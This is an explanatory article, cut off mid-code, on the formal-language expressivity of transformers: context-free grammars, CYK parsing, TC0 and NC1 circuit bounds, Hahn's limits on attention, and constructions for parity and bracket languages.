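# Can transformers recognise, generate and learn context-free grammars?

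## What does it mean for a transformer to recognise, generate or learn a context-free grammar?

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rules for building strings, each of which replaces one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. Such grammars describe nested structures such as matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, program syntax and, more roughly, the phrases of English. The linguist Noam Chomsky formalised the idea in 1956 and the computer scientist John Backus did so independently in 1959, according to *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models, contains nothing that looks like a grammar rule, yet transformers do well on code and prose. Researchers therefore want to know how much of a grammar a transformer can capture. Because a grammar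 specifies exactly which strings are correct, they can study this both by proving what a transformer computes and by counting its mistakes in experiments.

### Grammars and derivations

A context-free grammar consists of terminal symbols, non-terminal symbols, rules and a start symbol. Terminals are the tokens of the finished string, and non-terminals stand for phrases still to be expanded. Each rule has one non-terminal on the left and a string of symbols, possibly empty, on the right. The start symbol is one of the non-terminals, usually S. A derivation begins with S and applies one rule at a time until only terminals remain. The language of the grammar is the set of all strings that can be derived this way. A grammar "generates" a string if a derivation of it exists, which is different from a language model generating text.

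The usual example is Dyck-k, the language of correctly nested brackets of k types. For two types, four rules are enough, as *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) sets out. With round and curly brackets, and ε for the empty string, they are `S → ε`, `S → (S)`, `S → {S}` and `S → SS`. One derivation of the string `({})()` runs:

`S ⇒ SS ⇒ (S)S ⇒ ({S})S ⇒ ({})S ⇒ ({})(S) ⇒ ({})()`

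The same steps can be drawn as a tree with S at the root and two S branches below it. The left branch holds a pair of round brackets around a pair of curly brackets, and the right branch holds an empty pair of round brackets. A parser must recover this tree from the string alone.

A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some string more than one tree. The four rules above can group `()()()` as one pair followed by two, or as two followed by one. (They allow infinitely many trees, since S can become SS and one of the two can then become the empty string.) English sentences can be ambiguous too. In Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", "in my pajamas" can attach to the shooting or to the elephant. The bracket ambiguity comes from those particular rules. The grammar `S → (S)S`, `S → {S}S`, `S → ε` generates the same language unambiguously, because the next token always determines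 which rule to apply. Some context-free languages, however, have only ambiguous grammars.

Both bracket grammars are recursive because S reappears on the right-hand side of its own rules, so nesting has no limit and the language is infinite. A grammar without recursion generates a finite language, though possibly an enormous one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on grammars with seven levels of symbols, where each symbol expands into two or three symbols from the level below. No string exceeds 729 tokens, yet the hardest of these grammars probably generates more than 10^80 strings. A big enough network could in principle memorise any finite language. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) points out that naive memorisation takes exponentially many neurons, so even for finite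 languages it matters whether a network of moderate size can exploit the hierarchy.

Context-free languages lie between the regular and the context-sensitive languages. A regular language needs only a device with a fixed, finite number of states that scans the string once. Parity, the set of bit strings with an odd number of ones, needs two states. Two bracket types nested at most three deep need one state for each possible list of open brackets, fifteen in all, plus one for rejection. Without the depth limit, no finite number of states is enough, and the device needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Finite-state devices with a stack recognise exactly the context-free languages. A stack can check that the second half of a string mirrors the first, but not that it repeats the first in the same order, because the symbols come off the stack in reverse. The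 language of such repeated strings belongs to the larger class of context-sensitive languages, whose rules may depend on neighbouring symbols.

Adding probabilities turns a grammar into a distribution over strings. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), the probabilities of the rules for each non-terminal sum to one. A tree's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it, and a string's probability is the sum over all its trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*, calculate these probabilities for "Book the dinner flight" under a toy English grammar. The sensible tree has a probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, and a tree in which someone books a flight on behalf of the dinner has a probability of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the string has a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

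When rules are recursive and chosen at random, a derivation may never end. Suppose S opens a bracket pair with probability 0.6, leaving two new copies of S, and vanishes with probability 0.4. Copies of S then multiply faster on average than they disappear, and one derivation in three never ends. A grammar is called tight, or consistent, if its derivations end with probability 1, and the usual algorithms assume that it is.

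### Deciding membership with a table

The standard way to decide whether a grammar generates a string is the CYK algorithm (also written CKY), after John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami. It fills a table recording which symbol can yield which substring, starting with single tokens and working up to the whole string. It wants the grammar in Chomsky normal form, where every right-hand side is either one terminal or exactly two non-terminals, and any context-free grammar converts to this form (with a special rule for the empty string if necessary). For non-empty strings of Dyck-2, the following rules do:

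- `S → SS`, `S → OC`, `S → OT`, `S → PQ`, `S → PU`
- `T → SC` and `U → SQ`, each a balanced string followed by a closing bracket
- `O → (`, `C → )`, `P → {`, `Q → }`

For each span of two or more tokens, the algorithm tries every place to cut the span in two. If the left piece can be B, the right piece can be D, and the grammar has a rule `A → BD`, it writes A into the cell for that span. On `({})()` the table fills up like this:

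| Span length | Cuts tried | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | O, P, Q, C, O, C for the six tokens in order |
| 2 | 5 | S for `{}`, S for the final `()` |
| 3 | 8 | T for `{})` |
| 4 | 9 | S for `({})` |
| 5 | 8 | no entries |
| 6 | 5 | S for `({})()` |

The start symbol S covers the whole string, so the string belongs to the language. To fill the length-four cell for `({})`, the algorithm combines O, which covers the opening bracket, with the T already stored for the next three tokens. If each entry also points back to the two cells that produced it, the parse trees can be recovered from the table.

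Six tokens took 35 cuts. In general, n tokens take (n³ − n)/6 cuts, and the algorithm checks each one against the grammar's rules, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight. A string of 600 tokens takes nearly 36 million cuts. A computer running a loop can do this easily, but a transformer has to fit its computation into a much more rigid structure.

### One pass through a transformer

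A transformer turns each token into a vector that also encodes the token's position, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a score sⱼ for every position j that can be attended to, converts the scores into weights αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), and returns the weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. A small network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. After the last layer, a recogniser converts one vector, usually the final one, into a probability and accepts the string if that probability is at least one half.

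A weighted average can test whether a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. If every position has equal weight, and each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1, the average is zero exactly when the counts match. (This doesn't test nesting, since `)(` passes too.) The example also shows why numerical precision matters. In a string of 1,001 brackets, a surplus of one moves the average by less than 0.001, and longer strings need finer distinctions. With a fixed number of bits, equal weights over a long enough string round to zero. Theorists therefore often assume that the number of bits is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues explain in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2024). The choice of precision can change the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that at constant precision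 one pass does barely better than chance at computing the parity of long random strings, an obstacle that disappears at logarithmic precision. Proofs often simplify attention as well. In *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), for example, Jerad, Svete and colleagues let it average only over the positions with the highest score.

A feed-forward transformer, or fixed-depth transformer, makes one pass through the same number of layers regardless of input length, and none of its output returns as input before it answers. The small per-position network inside each layer is also called a feed-forward network. CYK, run as above, fills in spans of length two, then three, and so on up to n, so the number of sequential steps grows with the string. A fixed-depth transformer can do a lot of work in parallel, but only in a constant number of sequential steps.

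A model that generates text feeds its tokens back in as input, but each prediction comes from one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes how to turn such a model into a recogniser. The model writes a preset number of tokens after the input, then outputs an accept probability instead of a next token. If the preset number is zero, the recogniser is feed-forward; otherwise, the extra tokens act as a chain of thought, which the model reads before it answers.

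### Recognising, predicting and sampling

Formal language theory defines its classes by recognition, whereas language models predict tokens. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that experimenters often measure one and draw conclusions about the other. Their training method separates three tasks. Recognition takes a whole string and returns one bit, which indicates whether the string is in the language. Next-symbol prediction returns, at each position, the set of tokens that could come next in some valid string. In the language of balanced `()` and `{}` brackets, for example, the set after `({` is both opening brackets and `}`, and the set after `({})` is both opening brackets and the end of the string. Language modelling returns a probability for each possible next token, and sampling from those probabilities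 one token at a time generates strings.

Predicting next-symbol sets is at least as hard as recognition, if the recogniser is allowed one extra layer. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), a study of a rival architecture, turns a predictor that returns the right set after every valid prefix into a recogniser by adding a layer. This layer checks that each token, including the end-of-string token, belongs to the set predicted just before it. The first illegal token always follows a valid prefix, so the check catches it. Therefore, a network that cannot recognise a language even with the extra layer cannot predict that language's next-symbol sets either.

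A threshold on a whole string's probability does not reliably separate valid strings from invalid ones, because a valid string of a thousand tokens may have a far lower probability than a short invalid one. One definition in the survey by Strobl and colleagues applies the threshold to each token instead. A model generates a language if, for some fixed ε above zero, the strings in the language are exactly those whose every token has probability at least ε given the tokens before it. Any generator in this sense can be converted into a recogniser. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) objects that a probability still contains no parse tree. This is a fair objection about the output, but it leaves open what the network represents internally.

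Producing valid strings can be much easier than recognising them, because the sampler gets to choose the string. To sample from a grammar, it starts at S and applies a rule to each non-terminal until none is left. Allen-Zhu and Li made their training data this way, level by level. This always produces a valid string without any search, whereas a recogniser receives the tokens without the tree and has to find one. The contrast is even sharper for bit strings with an even number of ones. Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity, yet *Sampling and Certifying Symmetric Functions* (2023) notes that a circuit in which each output depends on only a constant number of inputs can sample such strings. The circuit takes random bits arranged in a circle and outputs, for each neighbouring pair, a one if the two differ and a zero otherwise. Going once around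 the circle returns to the starting bit, so the number of changes, and therefore of ones, is always even.

A language model cannot use that trick directly because it generates strings from left to right. It can choose every bit but the last at random, but then it needs the parity of all the bits so far. It can, however, avoid mistakes by generating only a narrow set of strings. A model that only ever writes `()()()` makes no mistakes on Dyck-2 but has captured very little of it. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also measure how varied the output is and how closely its probabilities match the grammar's.

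The same gap appears in learning. In a classical setting, a learner sees the strings of an unknown language one after another and knows only a list of candidate languages. To identify the language, it must settle on the right candidate after finitely many strings, and for many lists no algorithm can do this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, required only that, after some point, the learner always output new valid strings, and proved that this is possible for every countable list. In their example, the languages are arithmetic progressions of integers. No matter how many terms the learner has seen, it can't tell whether the progression continues below them, so identification fails. But given two terms x < y, it can keep adding y − x to y, and every result will be in the progression. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, under a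 technical condition on the generator, generating the whole language is impossible for every list where identification is impossible.

Computing exact next-token probabilities can require more than generating valid strings or recognising them. One example is a PCFG for even-length mirror strings over a and b, with the rules `S → aSa`, `S → bSb`, `S → aa` and `S → bb`, each with probability 1/4. Sampling from it is trivial, and recognition only requires comparing each token with its mirror image. But if the string so far is `aa`, it may be complete, it may be the first half of `aaaa`, or the middle may come later. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives a 2/3 chance that the string ends, 1/4 that the next token is a and 1/12 that it is b. Each complete string has only one parse tree, but the prefix fits many unfinished trees, and the prediction has to sum over all of them.

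In general, the probability of a token after a prefix is the total probability of all strings that begin with the prefix plus that token, divided by the total for the prefix alone. Each total includes every derivation of every continuation, and there are usually infinitely many. Nowak and Cotterell (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities*, compute the totals exactly, in time that again grows with the cube of the length. Their method fills a CYK table with probabilities instead of yes-or-no entries and computes the infinite sums with a single matrix inversion. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) shows that predicting one hidden word in the middle of a sentence requires similar sums, over derivations that fit the text on both sides. Some grammars need less computation. For the unambiguous bracket grammar, if it is tight, the next-token distribution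 depends only on the innermost open bracket.

Most theorems about transformers concern recognition, so it matters whether they also hold for language modelling. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) finds that they largely do, with some exceptions. Predicting token by token sometimes lets a transformer express more than it could as a recogniser, and some variants that are equivalent as recognisers differ when they compute probabilities.

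### Can it, will it, and from how much data?

Each of these tasks raises three separate questions. Expressivity concerns what some setting of the weights can compute, whether or not training finds it. Theorists usually require one setting to work for strings of every length, even though real models have a maximum input length, because with a maximum length every language is finite and the distinctions between classes disappear. Limits on expressivity can also show up on short strings. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

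Those failures concern learnability, which is whether a training procedure finds good weights from a feasible amount of data and computation. Good weights for parity exist, because other researchers have constructed them by hand. Butoi and colleagues trained 40 small transformers to recognise parity on strings of up to 40 symbols, and used some longer strings to choose between models. On strings of up to 500 symbols, the best transformer reached 60% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. On two bracket types nested at most three deep, another language with a known construction, the best reached 82%. The best LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, scored 100% on parity and 98% on brackets. The networks had only about 64,000 parameters, though in most cases larger ones did no better. A construction proves that suitable weights exist but not that gradient descent will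 find them, and a failed training run does not prove that there are none.

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. Even a learner with unlimited computing power can fail if its examples lack the necessary information. Suppose S in the unambiguous bracket grammar opens a pair with probability 1/4 and becomes the empty string otherwise. Only one string in 121 nests deeper than three levels, and only one in about 88,600 nests deeper than nine. A learner that has seen no string deeper than three levels has no evidence to distinguish Dyck-2 from the regular language of Dyck-2 strings nested at most three levels deep.

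## Why is a transformer of fixed depth thought unable to recognise every context-free language?

A transformer cannot learn a language that no setting of its weights recognises, however much data it is trained on. The standard argument that fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise some context-free languages treats the transformer as a Boolean circuit. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can do no more than a circuit with a constant number of layers of gates. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits are too shallow for some context-free languages, but this has not been proved.

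### From attention to threshold gates

A Boolean circuit combines input bits through gates, without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes if gates at the same level work at once. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. A problem belongs to TC0 if a family of threshold circuits solves it with constant depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input length. A threshold gate reads any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are ones, or in the mirrored version if at most k are, where k is fixed for each gate. AND, OR and NOT gates are special cases.

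Threshold gates are useful for counting. Suppose a circuit reads five bits, and gate gₖ is true when at least k of them are ones. The number of ones is odd exactly when `(g₁ and not g₂) or (g₃ and not g₄) or g₅` is true. For n bits, the same construction needs n threshold gates but no extra depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that every vector inside the transformer fits into c·log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. A lookup table of manageable size can then represent any function of such a vector. For example, with 1,024 tokens and c = 2, a vector has 20 bits and therefore about a million possible values, which is n². A circuit can implement the table with one AND gate for each possible input and, for each output bit, one OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. Including the negations, the circuit has depth 3 and about n^c gates.

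In their notation, an attention head gives position i the vector

`aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ`, with `Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)`,

where hⱼ is the vector at position j and s is the attention score after the exponential. A circuit can compute a whole layer as follows:

1. For every pair of positions, a lookup table returns s(hᵢ, hⱼ). The n² tables sit side by side, so this takes depth 3.
2. An addition circuit sums the n scores for each position to get Zᵢ. Call its depth D.
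3. Another lookup table divides each score by Zᵢ and multiplies the result by hⱼ. This again takes depth 3, because all three quantities have only about log n bits.
4. The addition circuit sums the n weighted vectors, at depth D.
5. A final lookup table applies the small per-position network, including the layer's normalisation and its shortcut connections, at depth 3.

One layer therefore takes depth 9 + 2D. A transformer with d layers takes depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d, where the extra 3 is for encoding the tokens and positions.

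Only the sums need threshold gates. A lookup table won't work for them because n vectors together have far too many possible values. Instead, the circuit can write the n numbers in binary, one under the other, and count the ones in each column. The units digits of all the column counts form one new number, the twos digits form another, and so on. This replaces n numbers with about log n numbers that have the same total. A second round leaves about log log n numbers, and small lookup tables reduce those to two, which a constant-depth circuit can add by working out all the carries at once. For floating-point numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal shift them to a common scale, add them exactly as long integers and round the result back to c·log n bits. D is therefore constant, and so is the depth of the whole circuit.

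They also prove that one machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any given input length. This condition, called uniformity, rules out circuit families that have an unrelated answer built in for each length. Such families can even solve undecidable problems, so comparing them with ordinary algorithms would make little sense. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) places transformers in the same class even with precision far beyond anything practical, so the precision assumption matters less than it may seem.

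The theorem applies to exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs. The constants could be large, so a real transformer may still solve a hard problem at the lengths people use. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism, which lets transformers train quickly by processing all positions at once. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would face a similar limit.

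### The ladder of complexity classes

TC0 is near the bottom of a ladder of classes, each of which contains the one above it in this table.

| Class | What its problems need | A typical problem | Proved larger than the class above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size, AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers | – |
| TC0 | The same with threshold gates | Parity, or adding n numbers | Yes |
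| NC1 | Logarithmic depth, polynomial size, gates with two inputs | Evaluating a Boolean formula | No |
| L | Logarithmic memory | Finding whether two points in an undirected graph are connected | No |
| NL | Logarithmic memory and the ability to guess | The same in a graph with one-way links | No |
| LogCFL | A logarithmic-memory translation into a context-free language | Greibach's language, described below | No |
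| P | Polynomial time | Evaluating a Boolean circuit | No |

Parity separates AC0 from TC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, whereas the threshold formula above computes it. No such proof is known for the larger classes, so every class from TC0 to P could in principle be the same. All context-free languages are in LogCFL by definition, so the argument against transformers needs a context-free language outside TC0.

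### Evaluating a formula by parsing it

Boolean formulas provide one. Take a grammar with two non-terminals, T for true formulas and F for false ones, and T as the start symbol:

- `T → 1`, `T → (T and T)`, `T → (T or T)`, `T → (T or F)`, `T → (F or T)`, `T → (not F)`
- `F → 0`, `F → (F and F)`, `F → (F and T)`, `F → (T and F)`, `F → (F or F)`, `F → (not T)`

The rules are truth tables, and the grammar generates exactly the true formulas. For example, in `((1 and 0) or (not (0 or 0)))`, `(1 and 0)` has the form `(T and F)`, so it is an F. `(0 or 0)` has the form `(F or F)`, so it is also an F, and its negation is a T. The whole formula therefore has the form `(F or T)`, which is a T, and the string belongs to the language. If the last 0 were a 1, the negation would be an F, the whole formula would have the form `(F or F)`, and the string would not belong to the language. The parentheses fix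 the parse tree unambiguously, so the only remaining task is to carry truth values up the tree.

Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a simple translation turns every other NC1 problem into it. The translation starts from a circuit of logarithmic depth whose gates have two inputs. If several gates use the output of the same gate, the translation gives each its own copy of that gate, until the circuit becomes a tree, which is a formula. A tree of depth c·log n with two branches at each gate has at most n^c leaves, so the formula has polynomial size. With the input bits substituted for the variables at the leaves, the formula is true exactly when the original circuit outputs 1.

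Suppose a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision recognised the true formulas of every length. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, TC0 circuits would recognise them too. Any NC1 problem would then have TC0 circuits, which could translate the input into a formula and evaluate it in constant depth, so TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the two classes differ, no such transformer recognises this language, however wide or well trained it is.

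The other half of Buss's theorem, that formula evaluation belongs to NC1, was harder to prove. A formula such as `(1 and (1 and (1 and …)))` can nest about as deeply as it is long, so evaluating it from the inside out would take steps in proportion to its length. Buss showed that a circuit of logarithmic depth is still enough, which is one reason researchers have studied transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

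### A regular language that is just as hard

A language without nesting can also be this hard to recognise. One example uses five cups in a row and a string of instructions, each of which rearranges the cups in a fixed way. The string belongs to the language if the instructions together return every cup to its original place. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a finite-state device with 120 states recognises the language, which makes it regular and therefore context-free. Yet David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem, too, is NC1-complete.

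Barrington's proof represents "false" by an instruction that leaves the cups in place and "true" by one that moves all five around in a cycle. To compute the AND of two conditions, represented by a and b, he performs a, then b, then a backwards, then b backwards. If either condition is false, the remaining moves cancel and the cups stay in place. If both are true, the result should again be a cycle through all five cups, as it is, for example, when a moves the cups 1→2→3→4→5→1 and b moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1. The four moves together then take 1→3→2→5→4→1. Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of instructions by four, so a circuit of depth c·log n becomes a string of polynomial length. A NOT needs one fixed extra rearrangement, and an OR is an AND with its inputs and output negated.

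The trick needs at least five cups to reach NC1. With four or fewer, the rearrangements break down into a few stages that constant-depth threshold circuits can handle one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal note that nobody knows whether TC0 contains all regular languages. So membership in TC0 doesn't follow the usual hierarchy of grammars. The cup language has no nesting but is probably outside TC0. Dyck-2 is in TC0 even though its unlimited nesting makes it non-regular.

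### The hardest context-free language

Some context-free languages may be harder still. In 1973 Sheila Greibach constructed a context-free language that is at least as hard as every other. She had already shown how to rewrite a grammar so that the right-hand side of each rule is one terminal followed by non-terminals. The rules `S → aSB`, `S → aB` and `B → b` have this form and generate strings of a's followed by equally many b's. A parser for such a grammar can keep a stack of the non-terminals it still has to expand. For each token it reads, it removes one non-terminal from the stack and may add new ones.

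Brackets can record these stack operations. Let round brackets stand for S and curly brackets for B, with an opening bracket for putting the symbol on the stack and a closing bracket for taking it off. Each token then becomes a set of options, one for each rule that produces it:

- a becomes either `){(` or `){`
- b becomes `}`

One opening round bracket goes in front, for the start symbol. For `aabb`, taking the first option for the first `a` and the second option for the second `a` gives `(){(){}}`, which is correctly nested. For `aab`, no choice of options gives a correctly nested string. In general, a string belongs to the original language exactly when some choice of one option per token produces correct nesting.

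Greibach's language consists of all sequences of option sets for which such a choice exists. Two types of bracket are enough because combinations of them can encode any number of other types. A recogniser for this language could recognise any context-free language after the input is replaced token by token, though the empty string needs separate treatment. The hard part is choosing the options, because a string of n tokens with two options each has 2ⁿ combinations. CYK avoids trying them all, but the number of sequential steps it needs grows with the length of the string.

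In 2001 Clemens Lautemann and colleagues showed that constant-depth circuits can translate every LogCFL problem into a variant of this language. So if fixed-depth transformers could recognise every context-free language, TC0 would equal LogCFL, and all the classes between them would coincide as well. The general claim that fixed-depth transformers cannot recognise at least one context-free language therefore assumes only that TC0 differs from LogCFL, which could be true even if TC0 equalled NC1. The specific claims about true formulas and cups need TC0 to differ from NC1.

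### Does TC0 differ from NC1?

On 10 August 2026, the entry *TC0 wires* in an online catalogue of open problems still listed this question as open. The lower bounds proved by then were weak. Any threshold circuit of depth d that computes parity needs about n^(1+ε) wires, where ε = 1/2.41^d. At depth 3 this is roughly n^1.07. At depth 10 the exponent is only 1.00015, so for a million input bits the bound is about 0.2% above a million wires, ignoring constants. Proving that formula evaluation needs n^(1+ε) wires, with the same fixed ε above zero at every constant depth, would be enough to separate the classes.

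There is also a known obstacle to finding a proof, called the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs rely on an easily checked property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. If small circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, which look random to any efficient test, no such property can exist, because checking for it would distinguish those functions from random ones. TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom, so a separation probably needs a different kind of argument.

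On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue dated 7 October, lists forty groups of results in theoretical computer science. One of them shows that algorithms with logarithmic memory can solve no more problems when they make random choices, but none separates TC0 from NC1. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that nothing in the release brought the question of P versus NP closer to an answer.

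Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, explained that researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't bear directly on TC0 and NC1, but it shows that a hardness assumption can be false even after a large body of research has relied on it for decades, so most experts' expectation that the two classes differ should now count as weaker evidence than it did.

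In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP. This roughly means that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end in a diagonalisation, an old technique that should let them get around the natural-proofs barrier. But algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and Fortnow argued in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

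Another November result concerns Boolean circuits more directly. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the previous record lower bound for an explicit problem on circuits with two-input gates as 3.1n, with a recent preprint reaching 3.5n. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contains a better bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. This bound grows as n times a power of log n, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The result is an advance, but it can't settle whether a fixed-depth transformer can recognise every context-free language, because element distinctness is already in TC0. A constant-depth circuit can solve it by comparing all pairs of items at once.

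None of these sources reports a proof that TC0 and NC1 are different or that they are equal, so the question was probably still open in early December 2026. Proving them different would make the limit on true formulas unconditional. If they were proved equal, this obstacle would disappear, but it wouldn't follow that a transformer can evaluate formulas, because Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem gives only an upper limit on what transformers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal did construct a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d, but only if the input includes a description of the circuit.

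### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits hold whether or not TC0 equals NC1, but they require stronger assumptions about attention. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) proved that no fixed-depth transformer with hard attention recognises parity or Dyck-2. In this kind of attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score, taking the first one if there is a tie. The result holds at any numerical precision and whatever functions the per-position networks compute.

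Hahn fixes a few input symbols to values that attract high attention scores, so that many heads read those symbols and ignore the rest. He does this for the first layer, then for the second, and so on. Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, he can keep the fixed symbols to any chosen fraction of the input, however small, and the output then depends on at most a constant number of the others. The transformer therefore can't recognise parity, because in a long enough string some unfixed bit has no effect on the output, although flipping it changes the right answer.

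Hahn's argument for brackets needs only one type of bracket. He sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing ones, then fixes at most another tenth of the symbols so that the attention heads attend to them. At least half of the string is still free, and the output depends on only a constant number of those free symbols. The rest can make the string balanced or unbalanced without changing the output.

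The method fails for languages in which a few symbols can determine whether a string belongs. For example, a single a in the second half of a string excludes it from the language of a's followed by equally many b's. Hahn describes how a hard-attention transformer recognises this language by searching for such a misplaced symbol. So hard attention can recognise this non-regular language but not parity, which is regular.

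Hahn's result for soft attention, the weighted averaging that real transformers use, concerns how confident the transformer can be in its answer. If all attention scores lie between −B and B, softmax gives no position in an input of length n a weight above e^(2B)/n. Changing one symbol may change the vector at that position a lot, but it affects every other position only through a weight of that size, so the vectors there change by at most a constant divided by n. The next layer averages many changes of order 1/n and one large change with a weight of order 1/n, so the total is again of order 1/n. Over a fixed number of layers, the constant grows but the change stays of order 1/n, as long as the per-position networks can't magnify small differences without limit.

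For long strings, the transformer must therefore give almost the same probability to two strings that differ in one bit, although one has an odd number of ones and the other an even number. If it confidently classifies one correctly, it will be confidently wrong about the other. Its average cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can't stay below one bit per string, the loss from assigning probability one half to everything. The same reasoning applies to Dyck-2, since changing one bracket makes a valid string invalid.

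### Parity with a very small margin

A recogniser can give two strings almost the same probability and still classify them differently, because it only has to put each probability on the correct side of one half. It could therefore be right every time, with a margin that shrinks as the strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a two-layer transformer that recognises parity in this way.

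Their transformer puts a special token at position 0, before the bits, making n positions in all. In the first layer, attention with equal weights computes k/n, where k is the number of ones. Each position i also has the value i/n, and its small network compares the two, outputting 1/n if i = k and zero otherwise. This marks the position whose number equals the count, whichever bit is there. For the string `101`, the count is 2, so position 2 is marked, even though it holds a zero.

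The second layer must determine whether the marked position is odd or even. One of its heads gives more weight to even positions, and the other to odd ones. The mark contributes more to the head that favours its position, so the sign of the difference between the heads gives the parity of k. If the scores are +1 for the favoured positions and −1 for the others, the difference is about 0.095 for `101` and about 0.0000015 for a string of 999 bits. It shrinks because the mark has size 1/n and its attention weight is also of order 1/n. The sign is correct at every length, but the probability gets very close to one half for long strings, as Hahn's bound requires.

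Chiang and Cholak then restored the confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. If the last vector contains the difference x and its negative −x, normalisation scales them to a fixed size and keeps their signs, however small x is. The output layer can multiply them by a large constant to bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

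Hahn's bound does not apply to this kind of layer normalisation, because the bound assumes that small differences can't be magnified without limit, and dividing by a standard deviation that approaches zero does exactly that. Practical implementations add a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, to the variance before taking the square root. With that value, one normalisation can enlarge a difference by a factor of at most about 316, apart from any learned rescaling, and Hahn's bound applies again to long enough strings. Chiang and Cholak also multiplied the attention scores by log n, so the scores no longer stay between fixed limits and a head can keep most of its weight on one position even in a long string.

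Layer normalisation and scaled scores don't help with true formulas. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers both, because its lookup tables don't depend on how sharply a function responds to its input. Parity is in TC0, and the only question was whether attention could produce the answer with enough confidence. Evaluating formulas, by contrast, needs more depth than any fixed number of layers provides if TC0 and NC1 differ.

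## Which context-free languages can a transformer of fixed depth recognise?

The circuit argument rules out only languages outside TC0, and many context-free languages are in TC0. Since TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can do, researchers usually prove that a transformer can recognise one of these languages by writing down suitable weights. They have done this for balanced brackets of one type, for several types nested up to a fixed depth and, under stronger assumptions, for several types nested without limit.

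### Counting brackets of one type

A string of round brackets is correctly nested if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and no prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones. Checking both conditions only requires counting. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) designed C-RASP, a small programming language for such tasks, and proved that every program in it compiles into a transformer with softmax attention.

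A C-RASP program is a list of operations. Each one computes a truth value or a whole number at every position i of the string. It can test which token is at i, combine truth values with "and" and "not", or add, subtract and compare numbers. Only the counting operation uses other positions. It returns the number of positions j ≤ i at which an earlier operation gave "true". The program accepts the string if its last operation is true at the last position. For Dyck-1, the program is:

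```
opens(i)      := number of j ≤ i where token j is "("
closes(i)     := number of j ≤ i where token j is ")"
violation(i)  := opens(i) < closes(i)
violations(i) := number of j ≤ i where violation(j) is true
matched(i)    := violations(i) = 0
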